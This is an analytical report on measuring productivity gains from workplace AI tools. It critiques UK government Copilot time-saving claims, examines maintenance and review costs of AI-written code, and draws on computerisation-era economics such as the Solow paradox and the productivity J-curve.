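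The cross-government trial relied on users' opinions to judge whether Copilot improved the quality of work. Some said their work had improved, while others worried about incorrect information. Staff in policy roles found that Copilot struggled with nuance, and human resources staff feared that a mistake in a grievance case could damage their organisation's reputation. These comments help show where to check AI's work, but they can't be used to adjust the reported saving of 26 minutes.

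### How minutes became national savings

The Government Digital Service calculated the average saving of 26 minutes a day from the ranges that users had ticked. It used the midpoint of each range and counted everyone in the top range as saving 60 minutes, which makes the average slightly too low if some people saved more. Over a working year, 26 minutes a day comes to 13 working days.

The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* described this as nearly two working weeks. Thirteen working days is more than two and a half, so here the press office made the saving look smaller than the survey implied. It then multiplied the saving by everyone in the trial, which produced the claim that Copilot could give 1,130 people a full year back:

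20,000 people × 13 days ÷ 230 working days = 1,130 years

This assumes that everyone with a licence saved as much time as the people who answered the survey. The more cautious averages of 21 and 9 minutes per licence would give totals of about 900 and 400 years.

If a civil servant costs £50,000 a year to employ, the full 1,130 years would be worth about £57 million before licence costs, even if all of that time became useful work. That is roughly an eight-hundredth of the £45 billion of savings that the press release linked to the trial. The £45 billion comes from a separate calculation, and the trial provides very little support for it.

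Each retelling stated the claim more confidently. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology". Microsoft's *What happens when you give 20,000 people Copilot* concluded that AI can deliver "measurable ROI, fast" (return on investment), although the Government Digital Service had measured neither the money gained nor the cost.

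Users in the coding trial reported saving 56 minutes a day, which works out at 28 working days a year, and the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* linked this to the same £45 billion. The Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) repeats the figure in advice that also helps teams build a business case. A team building one should at least try a lower figure as well, because the 56 minutes does not account for the quality of the code.

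The NHS figure was the most widely repeated. The government announced in October 2025 that saving 43 minutes a day amounted to five weeks a year per person. That assumes 260 working days a year, with no holidays; with 225 working days, it is a little over four weeks. The government also said that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month, which is roughly what 28,000 people, about the number in the trial, would save at 43 minutes a day.

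Part of the 400,000 hours came from multiplying a time saving per meeting or email by the number of meetings or emails. The NHS holds about a million online meetings a month, and the 83,333 hours that Copilot could save on note-taking works out at exactly five minutes per meeting. The 271,000 hours for summarising emails works out at about a minute and a half for each of the 10.3 million emails that staff send, though nobody would summarise most of those emails by hand.

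In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* used the 43 minutes to help justify giving Copilot to 505,000 people, and put the total saving at millions of hours a month. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* reports an internal estimate that this would free the equivalent of about 3,600 full-time staff for patient care. But if 505,000 people each saved 43 minutes a day, that would be equivalent to about 48,000 full-time staff. If 3,600 is right, either far fewer people will save 43 minutes, or only about 3 of those minutes will go to patient care.

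A freedom of information request later cast doubt on the 43 minutes. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, which relies on a report in the magazine *Private Eye*, the figure came from 86 case studies submitted by the participating organisations. Accenture, a consultancy that helps organisations install Copilot, wrote the evaluation. The same document apparently also gave savings of 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month, which is about 12 minutes a day. Office Watch points out that this matches HMRC's figure. The match may be a coincidence, but a planner who had to choose one number for office staff would be safer with 12 minutes than with 43.

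### Whether the finished work is better

Outside these trials, the best evidence on quality comes from work where someone other than the user can judge the result. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents also gave better service, while the most experienced became slightly faster and slightly worse. Customers were less likely to ask for a manager, a sign of quality that didn't depend on the agents' own judgement. The gain in speed therefore understates the benefit for beginners and overstates it for the most experienced agents.

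In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Expert graders rated the proposals of people working alone with AI about as highly as those of pairs without it. A firm that only counted proposals would have missed this. However, the graders saw only written proposals, and some of the best-written ones might have made poor products.

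The person who receives a piece of work may lose time because of its faults. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 American office workers in *Harvard Business Review*. The survey asked about "workslop", the researchers' word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty per cent said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. People also sent one another bad work before AI, and the respondents were guessing both the time and whether AI was to blame. BetterUp sells training that might help, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

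Even so, the survey identifies lost time that none of the UK's headline figures includes. Suppose an official saves 30 minutes by using AI to write a briefing, but the briefing is longer and vaguer than one written without it. If ten colleagues each spend 5 extra minutes working out what it means, the department loses 20 minutes overall. The official would still truthfully report saving 30 minutes, and each colleague would probably attribute the extra 5 minutes to a busy day.

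Time savings can also understate the benefit. In DWP's interviews, some users said that senior colleagues had praised writing they would previously have criticised, and one thought Copilot had saved colleagues time because the user had fewer questions to ask them. About 60 per cent of those who saved time said they had put some of it into improving their work. If their readers noticed the difference, the department benefited by more than the time saved. An evaluator could find out by asking the readers.

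## Maintenance and other costs that arrive later

Some faults in a piece of work appear only months after an evaluator has checked it, when somebody relies on the work or tries to change it. By then the evaluator has usually stopped measuring. A six-month pilot, like the one at the Department for Work and Pensions, captures nearly all the time AI saves on producing work but little of the time people later spend correcting it, so it makes the tool look better than it is.

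The problem is easiest to see in software, which needs upkeep for as long as people use it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis by the software engineer Barry Boehm in which maintenance made up around 70 per cent of software's total cost.

Programmers use three terms to describe this later work. Technical debt is the extra future work that a shortcut creates. Copying a block of code into five places is faster than writing it once for shared use, but anyone who changes it later has to find all five copies. Code churn is the share of new code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it. Review load is the amount of other people's work each reviewer has to check.

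### The break-even point

Suppose a feature takes 10 hours to write without AI and 7 with it, then needs 5 hours of upkeep a year for three years. If AI has no effect on upkeep, the total falls from 25 hours to 22, so a 30 per cent saving on writing is a 12 per cent saving overall. If the code written with AI needs 20 per cent more upkeep, 18 hours instead of 15, the total is 25 hours either way. The saving an evaluator reports then depends on when the measuring stops:

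| Measuring stops | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| After 1 year | 15 | 13 | 13% |
| After 2 years | 20 | 19 | 5% |
| After 3 years | 25 | 25 | 0% |

The general rule is:

break-even rise in upkeep = hours saved on writing ÷ hours of upkeep without AI

The break-even rise here is 3 ÷ 15, or 20 per cent. If Boehm's 70 per cent is right and the other 30 per cent is all writing, it falls to 13 per cent.

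Many organisations value an hour today more than an hour in three years' time. They can allow for this with a discount rate, which shrinks each later cost by a fixed proportion for every year of delay. With a discount rate of r, and upkeep of M₁, M₂ and M₃ hours in the three years:

break-even rise = hours saved on writing ÷ [M₁/(1+r) + M₂/(1+r)² + M₃/(1+r)³]

Discounting future hours at 10 per cent a year helps the tool a little. The 15 hours of upkeep count as 12.4, so the tool breaks even at a 24 per cent rise in upkeep, up from 20 per cent. But if AI raised upkeep by half, the tool would break even only at a discount rate of about 65 per cent a year.

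Maintenance also changes how much a whole team can produce. Suppose a team has 2,500 hours a year and, before AI, spends 1,000 of them writing 100 new features and 1,500 maintaining the features of the previous three years. AI then cuts the time to write a feature from 10 hours to 7, and the team does all its maintenance before writing anything new.

| | New features if upkeep per feature is unchanged | New features if upkeep per feature rises 20% |
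|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 143 | 143 |
| Year 2 | 112 | 92 |
| Year 3 | 103 | 85 |

Anyone who measured only the first year would report a gain of 43 per cent in both cases. Output eventually settles at about 114 features a year in the first case and 100 in the second. Some of the early gain fades even when AI writes code that is just as easy to maintain, because the team has more code to look after.

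### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) found a burst of this kind in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They used configuration files stored alongside the code to identify 806 public projects that had adopted the code editor Cursor. They then compared how these projects and 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted it changed over the same months. Commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project, rose by 55 per cent in the first month after adoption and 15 per cent in the second. After that, the researchers detected no gain.

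Two measures of quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent, mostly because the projects had more code. A score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 per cent, and it was about 9 per cent higher with Cursor even after the researchers allowed for the projects' size and pace.

The added complexity probably explains only part of the slump. The researchers estimate that doubling a project's complexity would cut the lines added the next month by 65 per cent, but complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less. The matched projects may also have used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with unaided work.

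*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to coding agents, which most of the projects studied adopted in mid-2025. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36 per cent on average and lines added by 77 per cent, and output was still higher six months later. In 117 projects that already used AI in their code editors, agents brought no reliable gain in output, yet code complexity rose by 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in the first group. Some of the gap in quality between adopters and the projects they were matched with had opened before the agents arrived, so the agents can't have caused all of it.

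Teams may be able to avoid some of the damage by writing good instructions for their AI tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after projects adopted agents, complexity rose by 27 per cent in those with more developed instructions and by 53 per cent in those with the least developed. Output grew by a similar amount in both groups. Teams that write good instructions may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

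### What happens to the code afterwards

A complexity score predicts later problems, and researchers can check that prediction by following what happens to the code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 public projects over about a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's lines. The estimated rate was 11 per cent higher for agents' lines, with a confidence interval from 15 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher.

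Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0 per cent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 per cent of those written by people. The overall rate of corrective work was 49 per cent higher for agents' code, though the interval runs from 5 to 112 per cent. Agents also introduced serious security warnings at a 51 per cent higher rate per line. Some of the "human" code probably came from undeclared AI use, which would make the true differences larger.

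Bug fixing is only part of maintenance, so a 49 per cent rise in it raises total maintenance by much less. In the worked example, the rise would cancel the saving on writing code only if bug fixing took up more than about 40 per cent of maintenance hours. That calculation assumes that hours rise in proportion to lines of code, but a one-line fix can take all day.

Rahman and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about all such comparisons. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways that a reasonable researcher might have chosen. Code from tools that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, the result depended on the method. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as separate evidence, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in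 15 of 22 analyses. But lines in the same project tend to change together, and a commit that deletes 500 lines is closer to one event than to 500. When the researchers allowed for this, developers changed Devin's code sooner in only 3 analyses.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no clear difference in overall maintenance, but their result for extra corrective work depended on how they separated bug fixes from other changes. The 49 per cent figure is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

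Studies of churn also conflict. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the analytics company GitClear reported that churn rose as AI use spread, while an academic study of projects that used generative AI found no significant change. GitClear compared periods before and after Copilot's release, so it could not separate AI's effects from those of other changes. Low churn is also hard to interpret, because code may go unchanged when it works well or when developers are afraid to change it.

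An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, recruited 151 people, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without, and those using AI finished about 31 per cent faster. The researchers then gave these solutions at random to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original solution had been written with AI. In this case, a saving like the one in the worked example was not lost when other developers extended the code.

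The experiment took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents, and covered one small application. It could not have detected the slow build-up of complexity across a large project that the studies of Cursor and agents measured. Both results could be right if individual pieces of AI-written code are easy enough to work on but people add too many of them.

### The load on reviewers

Some of the extra work falls on colleagues before the code is in use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can check before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company for 28 months. The company reached its target in April 2026.

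The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while AI review expanded to cover 84 per cent of them. Part of the gain therefore came from people checking less, and if more faults get through as a result, fixing them will take time later.

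The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. But the researchers had no data on defects or on incidents, in which software fails in use. The number of reverts also rose, even though their share fell, because developers opened more pull requests. By April 2026, AI use had multiplied each developer's pull requests by an estimated 1.8 and their reverts by an estimated 1.4.

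The extra checking may fall on the people with the least time to spare. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that total output rose in the open-source projects it studied after Copilot arrived, mainly because of less experienced contributors. The core developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own. An evaluator who timed only the contributors using Copilot would have missed this loss.

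### Failures after release

Google's DORA programme surveys software teams about how fast and how reliably they release changes. In 2024, a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 per cent fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5 per cent fall in their pace, according to TechTarget. The 2025 survey, of nearly 5,000 people, found that AI adoption was associated with a faster pace but still with lower stability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the lower stability to weak automated testing and slow feedback, which can leave teams overwhelmed by a larger volume of changes. These are correlations between survey answers, and teams in a hurry may both adopt AI and break things more often.

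Faros AI, which analyses engineering data for companies, reports much larger figures. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, based on records covering 22,000 developers, gives a 243 per cent rise in incidents per pull request and a 54 per cent rise in bugs per developer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, notes that developers' individual gains persisted in these records but that the problems grew several times faster. Faros sells tools to companies worried about such problems, and incident counts also rise when teams record incidents more carefully. The surveys and the records agree on the direction, but neither is good evidence of how much AI contributed.

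### Costs outside code

Office work has no equivalent of a revert log, so extra work that appears later is harder to trace back to the AI tool. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to make 1,000 decisions and saves 10 minutes on each, or 167 hours in all. The share of wrong decisions rises by 2 percentage points, which adds 20 errors. If each error leads to an appeal that takes 8 hours, the office will spend 160 hours on appeals the following year. If the pilot ended before the appeals arrived, the office would report the full 167 hours as saved, and the appeals team would record a heavier workload without linking it to the AI.

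Staff may also lose skills they no longer practise. This affects an organisation only when the tool fails, or when somebody has to judge whether its output is right. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. Seventy-three per cent agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of skills, the highest share for any of the ten risks they rated. Participants also said that AI helped them learn, and about 90 per cent regularly checked the code it wrote. The survey measures worry about what might happen, not actual loss of skills. An employer could measure the loss by setting staff a short task without AI each year and comparing the results.

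Using AI can also leave a firm, over time, with too few people who understand the work. A firm that gives its simplest tasks to AI can hire fewer beginners, which immediately saves on salaries and supervision. Years later, it may have too few experienced people to check what AI produces, and have to hire them from firms that kept training beginners. The beginners it does hire may learn less if senior staff stop commenting on their work, as reviewers increasingly did at the company that He and colleagues studied. But AI might also teach beginners faster, and future systems might need less checking, so the harm could turn out to be small.

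Dependence on a supplier is another deferred cost. Suppose a tool costs £500 per person a year and saves £1,500 of work. If the price rises to £2,000, a gain of £1,000 becomes a loss of £500. A firm that can return to its old way of working can avoid that loss by cancelling the contract, but one that has cut staff or let skills lapse may have to pay. The risk is smaller where suppliers compete. The company in the pull request study stopped using Cursor in February 2026, about seven months after its logs for Claude Code began. Prices can also fall, but spending may rise anyway as people use more. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) describes rising spending on AI that has yet to produce a comparable increase in innovation.

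### When AI lowers later costs

A short measurement window can also hide a benefit. Suppose a developer spends 4 hours using AI to tidy up an old feature, which cuts its remaining upkeep from 15 hours to 9. Over three years the firm saves a net 2 hours, but an evaluator who stops at the end of the month records 4 hours of work and no new features. The same evaluator would also miss the benefit of extra tests, which take time now and catch faults later.

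AI probably does a lot of this work. Besides the clean-up at Anthropic, some of the professionals Jahan and colleagues surveyed credited AI with better tests and code that was easier to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that used AI before adopting agents, the density of explanatory comments in the code rose by 22 per cent, which should help the next person to read it.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, scanned the code before and after 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 projects. About 9 per cent of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 23 per cent of those problems were still in the latest version. But the assistants also fixed problems, and removed about 7,000 more "code smells" (minor faults such as unused variables) than they added.

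The AI commits added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed, a net increase of 7,000 to 8,000. Across all kinds of problems, the totals added and fixed are close, but one security hole can do far more harm than an unused variable, so the net effect probably isn't favourable. The study had no comparison group of human commits, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

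AI can also speed up maintenance. If code written with AI needs 20 per cent more maintenance, but AI cuts the time that maintenance takes by 30 per cent, the feature in the worked example needs 12.6 hours of maintenance. The total is then 19.6 hours instead of 25, a saving of 22 per cent. Agents already do some of this work, and made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' code that Xia and Miller tracked. Later models may cut the hours further, because developers maintaining 2026 code in 2029 will have newer tools.

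This saving doesn't all belong to the decision to write code with AI, however. A firm could write the feature by hand and still use AI to maintain it:

written by hand, maintained with AI: 10 + 10.5 = 20.5 hours

written and maintained with AI: 7 + 12.6 = 19.6 hours

Writing with AI now saves less than an hour, or about 4 per cent. The 22 per cent is the right figure for a firm deciding whether to use AI at all, and the 4 per cent is right for one deciding which jobs to give it. With slightly different assumptions, the 4 per cent would be negative. Nobody can tell from the time saved on writing whether that figure is positive or negative, so somebody has to track the work afterwards and count the hours spent on it.

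### Figures to ask for at 3, 6 and 12 months

The most useful evidence comes from tracking all the changes a team made in one month, with and without AI, for a year. In Xia and Miller's data, the gap in corrective work opened within weeks and then held fairly steady, so a check at three months should catch much of it. The Cursor projects' speed gain took two months to disappear, and their complexity was still high at six months. A check at twelve months gives rarer failures time to happen.

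| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | Changes that somebody later undid | Faults that people patched instead |
| Rework rate | Unplanned releases made to fix a bug that affected users | Bugs that nobody has fixed yet |
| Change failure rate | Changes that disrupted the service and needed a fix | Code that works but is hard to alter |
| Upkeep hours | Staff time on existing work, with AI costs listed separately | Work the team has postponed |

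In DORA's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development*, the median respondent reported a change failure rate and a rework rate that were each between 8 and 16 per cent. Some teams can compare their own figures with these, but a team's record from before it adopted AI is a better comparison, because teams count failures differently.

Each failure rate should come with the total number of failures, since a stable rate on twice as many changes means twice as many failures. Comparisons between agents' code and people's should also use code of the same age. In Xia and Miller's raw data, 76 per cent of agents' lines and 66 per cent of people's were still unchanged at the end of the study, but the agents' lines were newer. Their advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for age and compared code within the same project. The share of changes that a person commented on is also useful,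 because it can fall for months before any failure rate changes.

An organisation that publishes results from a six-week trial won't have most of these figures. A reader can still ask how many hours of upkeep the work normally needs and put the answer into the break-even formula. If AI saves 10 per cent of the writing time on the feature in the worked example, a 7 per cent rise in upkeep would cancel the gain.

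## From saved time to company output: the computerisation debate

Even when an AI tool saves time after accounting for checking, corrections and later upkeep, an organisation gains only if it uses that time to produce more or pays for fewer hours. Economists faced the same problem with computers. American companies spent heavily on them in the 1970s and 1980s, but for years nobody could find the benefit in the national figures.

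### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Rogelberg, US productivity growth had dropped from 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 per cent afterwards. Brynjolfsson (1993) pointed out in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* that computing power in the US economy grew more than a hundredfold over roughly the same period. Attewell (1994) remarked in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* that at first glance nobody could seriously argue that the technology was ineffective, since it had changed so many products and so much of daily life.

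Brynjolfsson thought it too early to conclude that computers had been a poor investment. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, delay, redistribution and mismanagement. LibreTexts' *The Paradox* reproduces these groups.

Mismeasurement means that statisticians missed some of the output. Cash machines are the usual example. Customers who can withdraw money at midnight write fewer cheques, so a bank that counts cheques as output seems to produce less after it improves its service. The official figures looked especially poor in services, where output is hard to count, as it is in government. But statisticians had always struggled to measure services. An error that stays the same size doesn't slow growth, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error was growing.

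Under the delay explanation, firms needed years to learn how to use computers, so the benefits should grow with time after the purchase. Economists could test this only once they had several years of data on individual firms.

Redistribution means that firms used computers to take business from one another. If two insurers each buy software to find the other's most profitable customers, each can truthfully report that the software won it new business, even though the industry sells no more insurance than before. The economist Kevin Stiroh later found evidence against this as the main explanation. The industries that had invested most heavily in computers by the mid-1990s later had larger increases in productivity growth than other industries, which is hard to explain if their firms were only taking customers from one another.

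The mismanagement explanation is that firms wasted the money they spent on computers. Rogelberg recounts that computers made reports easy to produce, and companies printed very detailed ones on reams of paper. Early studies found poor returns. Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar spent on information technology in US manufacturing brought in only about 80 cents of value. Gary Loveman found no contribution from the technology in data on 60 manufacturing business units from 1978 to 1984. But he had so few units, and computers were such a small part of their spending, that he could not have distinguished a modest benefit from none.

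### Returns inside firms

Better data became available in the early 1990s. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt circulated *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* in 1993 and published a revised study in 1996 that covered 367 large American firms from 1987 to 1991. They compared each firm's output with its spending on computers, computer staff, other equipment and other labour, and estimated how much more a firm produced when it had more of one input and the same amount of the others.

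Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that an extra dollar of computer equipment was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year. Part of that only covers depreciation, because computers go out of date quickly. A machine that lasts three years loses about a third of its original value each year, which leaves a net return of about 48 cents. They concluded that the productivity paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least in their sample.

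A return of 48 per cent a year is suspiciously high, since firms should have kept buying computers until it fell. Successful firms may buy more computers, in which case the calculation wrongly attributes their success to the computers. The computers may also have needed other spending, such as training, that the calculation left out.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt's next study, published in 2003, helps separate these explanations. It followed 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between good and bad firms. Over one year, extra computers added about as much output as they cost. Over five to seven years, they added up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this to firms changing how they worked in the intervening years. Errors in the records of computer spending could explain part of the pattern, because they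 obscure a small change over one year more than a large one over seven.

A 1998 study, based on a survey of how large firms organised their work, found that firms that combined computers with decentralised working, in which staff made more decisions for themselves, were about 5 per cent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept the old organisation could do worse than firms with neither. Well-run companies may be more likely to do both, so the combination may not explain the whole difference. Still, an average over all the firms that bought computers would have hidden the difference between those that reorganised and those that didn't, and averages over firms that adopt AI may do the same.

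### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that such delays had happened before. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in about 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who switched often replaced one large steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same overhead shafts and belts. Machines still had to stand where the shafts ran, and the shafts had to keep turning even if only one machine was working.

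The larger gain came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and owners were slow to build one while the old one still made money. Productivity growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the decade before. David attributed roughly half of this increase to the spread of electric motors.

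David's comparison explains how a tool can save a few minutes in an unchanged process and do little else. It is weaker as a forecast, because he chose a technology that eventually succeeded, and many others with disappointing early results never improved.

### The revival and its end

Computers did show up in the productivity statistics within a decade of Solow's remark, so the remark was not proof that they were useless. According to Rogelberg, US productivity growth was about 1.5 percentage points a year higher from 1995 to 2005. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which investment in information technology and gains in efficiency contributed about equally to the increase. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

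Some economists blamed the new slowdown on measurement, since people pay little or nothing for search engines and social networks. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this explanation in 2017. He calculated that the US would have produced about $2.7 trillion more in 2015 if productivity had kept growing as it did from 1995 to 2004. For measurement to explain the slowdown, the uncounted value of such services would have to be about that large, but estimates of what people gain from the internet fell well short. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, regardless of how much digital technology they used.

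Syverson's method also works for a single company. Suppose a firm with sales of £200 million says that AI has made it 10 per cent more productive, but that the benefit doesn't appear in its accounts. It should be able to point to shorter waits, better products or lower prices worth around £20 million.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson also helped develop a theory of when productivity measurements are misleading. In 2021 he, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock described the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls after a firm adopts a major new technology and later rises above where it started. The firm has to redesign its processes and retrain people. Accountants record this work as a cost but don't count the better-organised firm that results as output.

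A hypothetical firm has 100 staff, who each produce one unit of output a year. It adopts an AI system and assigns ten people to reorganising the work for two years.

| Year | Staff on normal work | Output per person on normal work | Recorded output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 105 |
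| 3 | 100 | 1.15 | 115 | 115 |

The last column values the reorganisation at what the ten people would otherwise have produced. Recorded output does not include this work, so it misleadingly falls by 10 per cent in the first year. The 28 per cent rise over the next two years is also misleading, because part of it comes from the ten people returning to their normal jobs, and the lasting gain is 15 per cent.

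The firm also takes a long time to recover its costs. Over years 1 to 3 it records 299.5 units of output, compared with the 300 it would have produced without the system. An evaluator who stops after year 1 will call the project a failure, and one who uses year 1 as the baseline will report nearly double the true gain.

The three economists estimated that productivity across the US economy in 2017, counting all inputs, was about 16 per cent higher than the official measure. The difference came from unrecorded investment connected with computers and software.

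Evidence of a J-curve among firms using AI comes mainly from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, used US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in the short run at firms that adopted AI, but earlier adopters tended to grow faster than other firms over a longer period. Adjusting for the kinds of firm that choose AI raised the estimated short-run loss to about 60 percentage points. That isn't believable for a typical factory, so the size of the dip is very uncertain. The data also predate ChatGPT, and a chatbot subscription may need less reorganisation than AI on a production line.

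### Bottlenecks

Saved time can also fail to become output because the work that AI speeds up is only one stage of a longer process. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up, a result now called Amdahl's law:

overall gain = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the total time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time needed to release a piece of software, and AI makes coding three times faster:

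1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25

The release takes 20 per cent less time, so it is 1.25 times faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing code at 25 to 35 per cent of software development. Even if AI did all of that instantly, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster.

The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before, which may be too optimistic. The same review cites records covering more than 10,000 developers, collected by Faros AI. Teams that used a lot of AI merged 98 per cent more code changes and completed 21 per cent more tasks, but took 91 per cent longer to review changes. Suppose review was originally 20 per cent of the release in the example above, and also took 91 per cent longer:

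1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.38 + 0.5) = 1.02

Almost all of the gain disappears. But AI may also speed up the other stages. If everything except coding became 1.5 times faster, the release would be about 1.8 times faster.

### Much more code, few extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of a coding gain remains at the end of the development process. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

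They studied tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work under supervision, and agents that work alone. For developers who adopted all of these, output changed as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
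| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer reports in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers say they can do a day's work in minutes. That could be true of some tasks even if developers release only 30 per cent more software.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and making design decisions. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If the previous stage's output carries a weight of θ, and AI increases it without limit while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of:

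(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

With a weight of one half, even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26 per cent. The calculation does not account for developers moving time from writing code to reviewing it, so it probably understates what a well-run team could achieve.

People may start using a new tool just as they begin a big project, which would inflate the figures at every stage. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same test on coding tools without AI. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which may face fewer obstacles between finished code and use.

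More releases don't always mean more value, either. The researchers tracked four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in three of them and hardly at all in the fourth. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps find almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Until total use rises, a developer who gains users may be taking them from competitors, as the insurers did.

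### Slack and new tasks

Small amounts of saved time are hard for an employer to use. Sixty people who each save ten minutes a day free ten hours between them, but nobody can do another job in ten minutes. Demand may also be fixed. A payroll department that finishes early has no more payslips to produce, so its productivity rises only if the company pays for fewer hours.

Employers often turn saved time into a smaller wage bill slowly, by not replacing people who leave. Executives in four countries expect about two-thirds of job losses from AI to come from hiring fewer people, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). A firm that saves 5 per cent of its hours and loses 10 per cent of its staff each year would need at least six months to reduce its wage bill to match, and longer if the people who left worked outside the departments that saved the time. A company's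 accounts will therefore show a smaller saving than its staff have truthfully reported, at least for a while.

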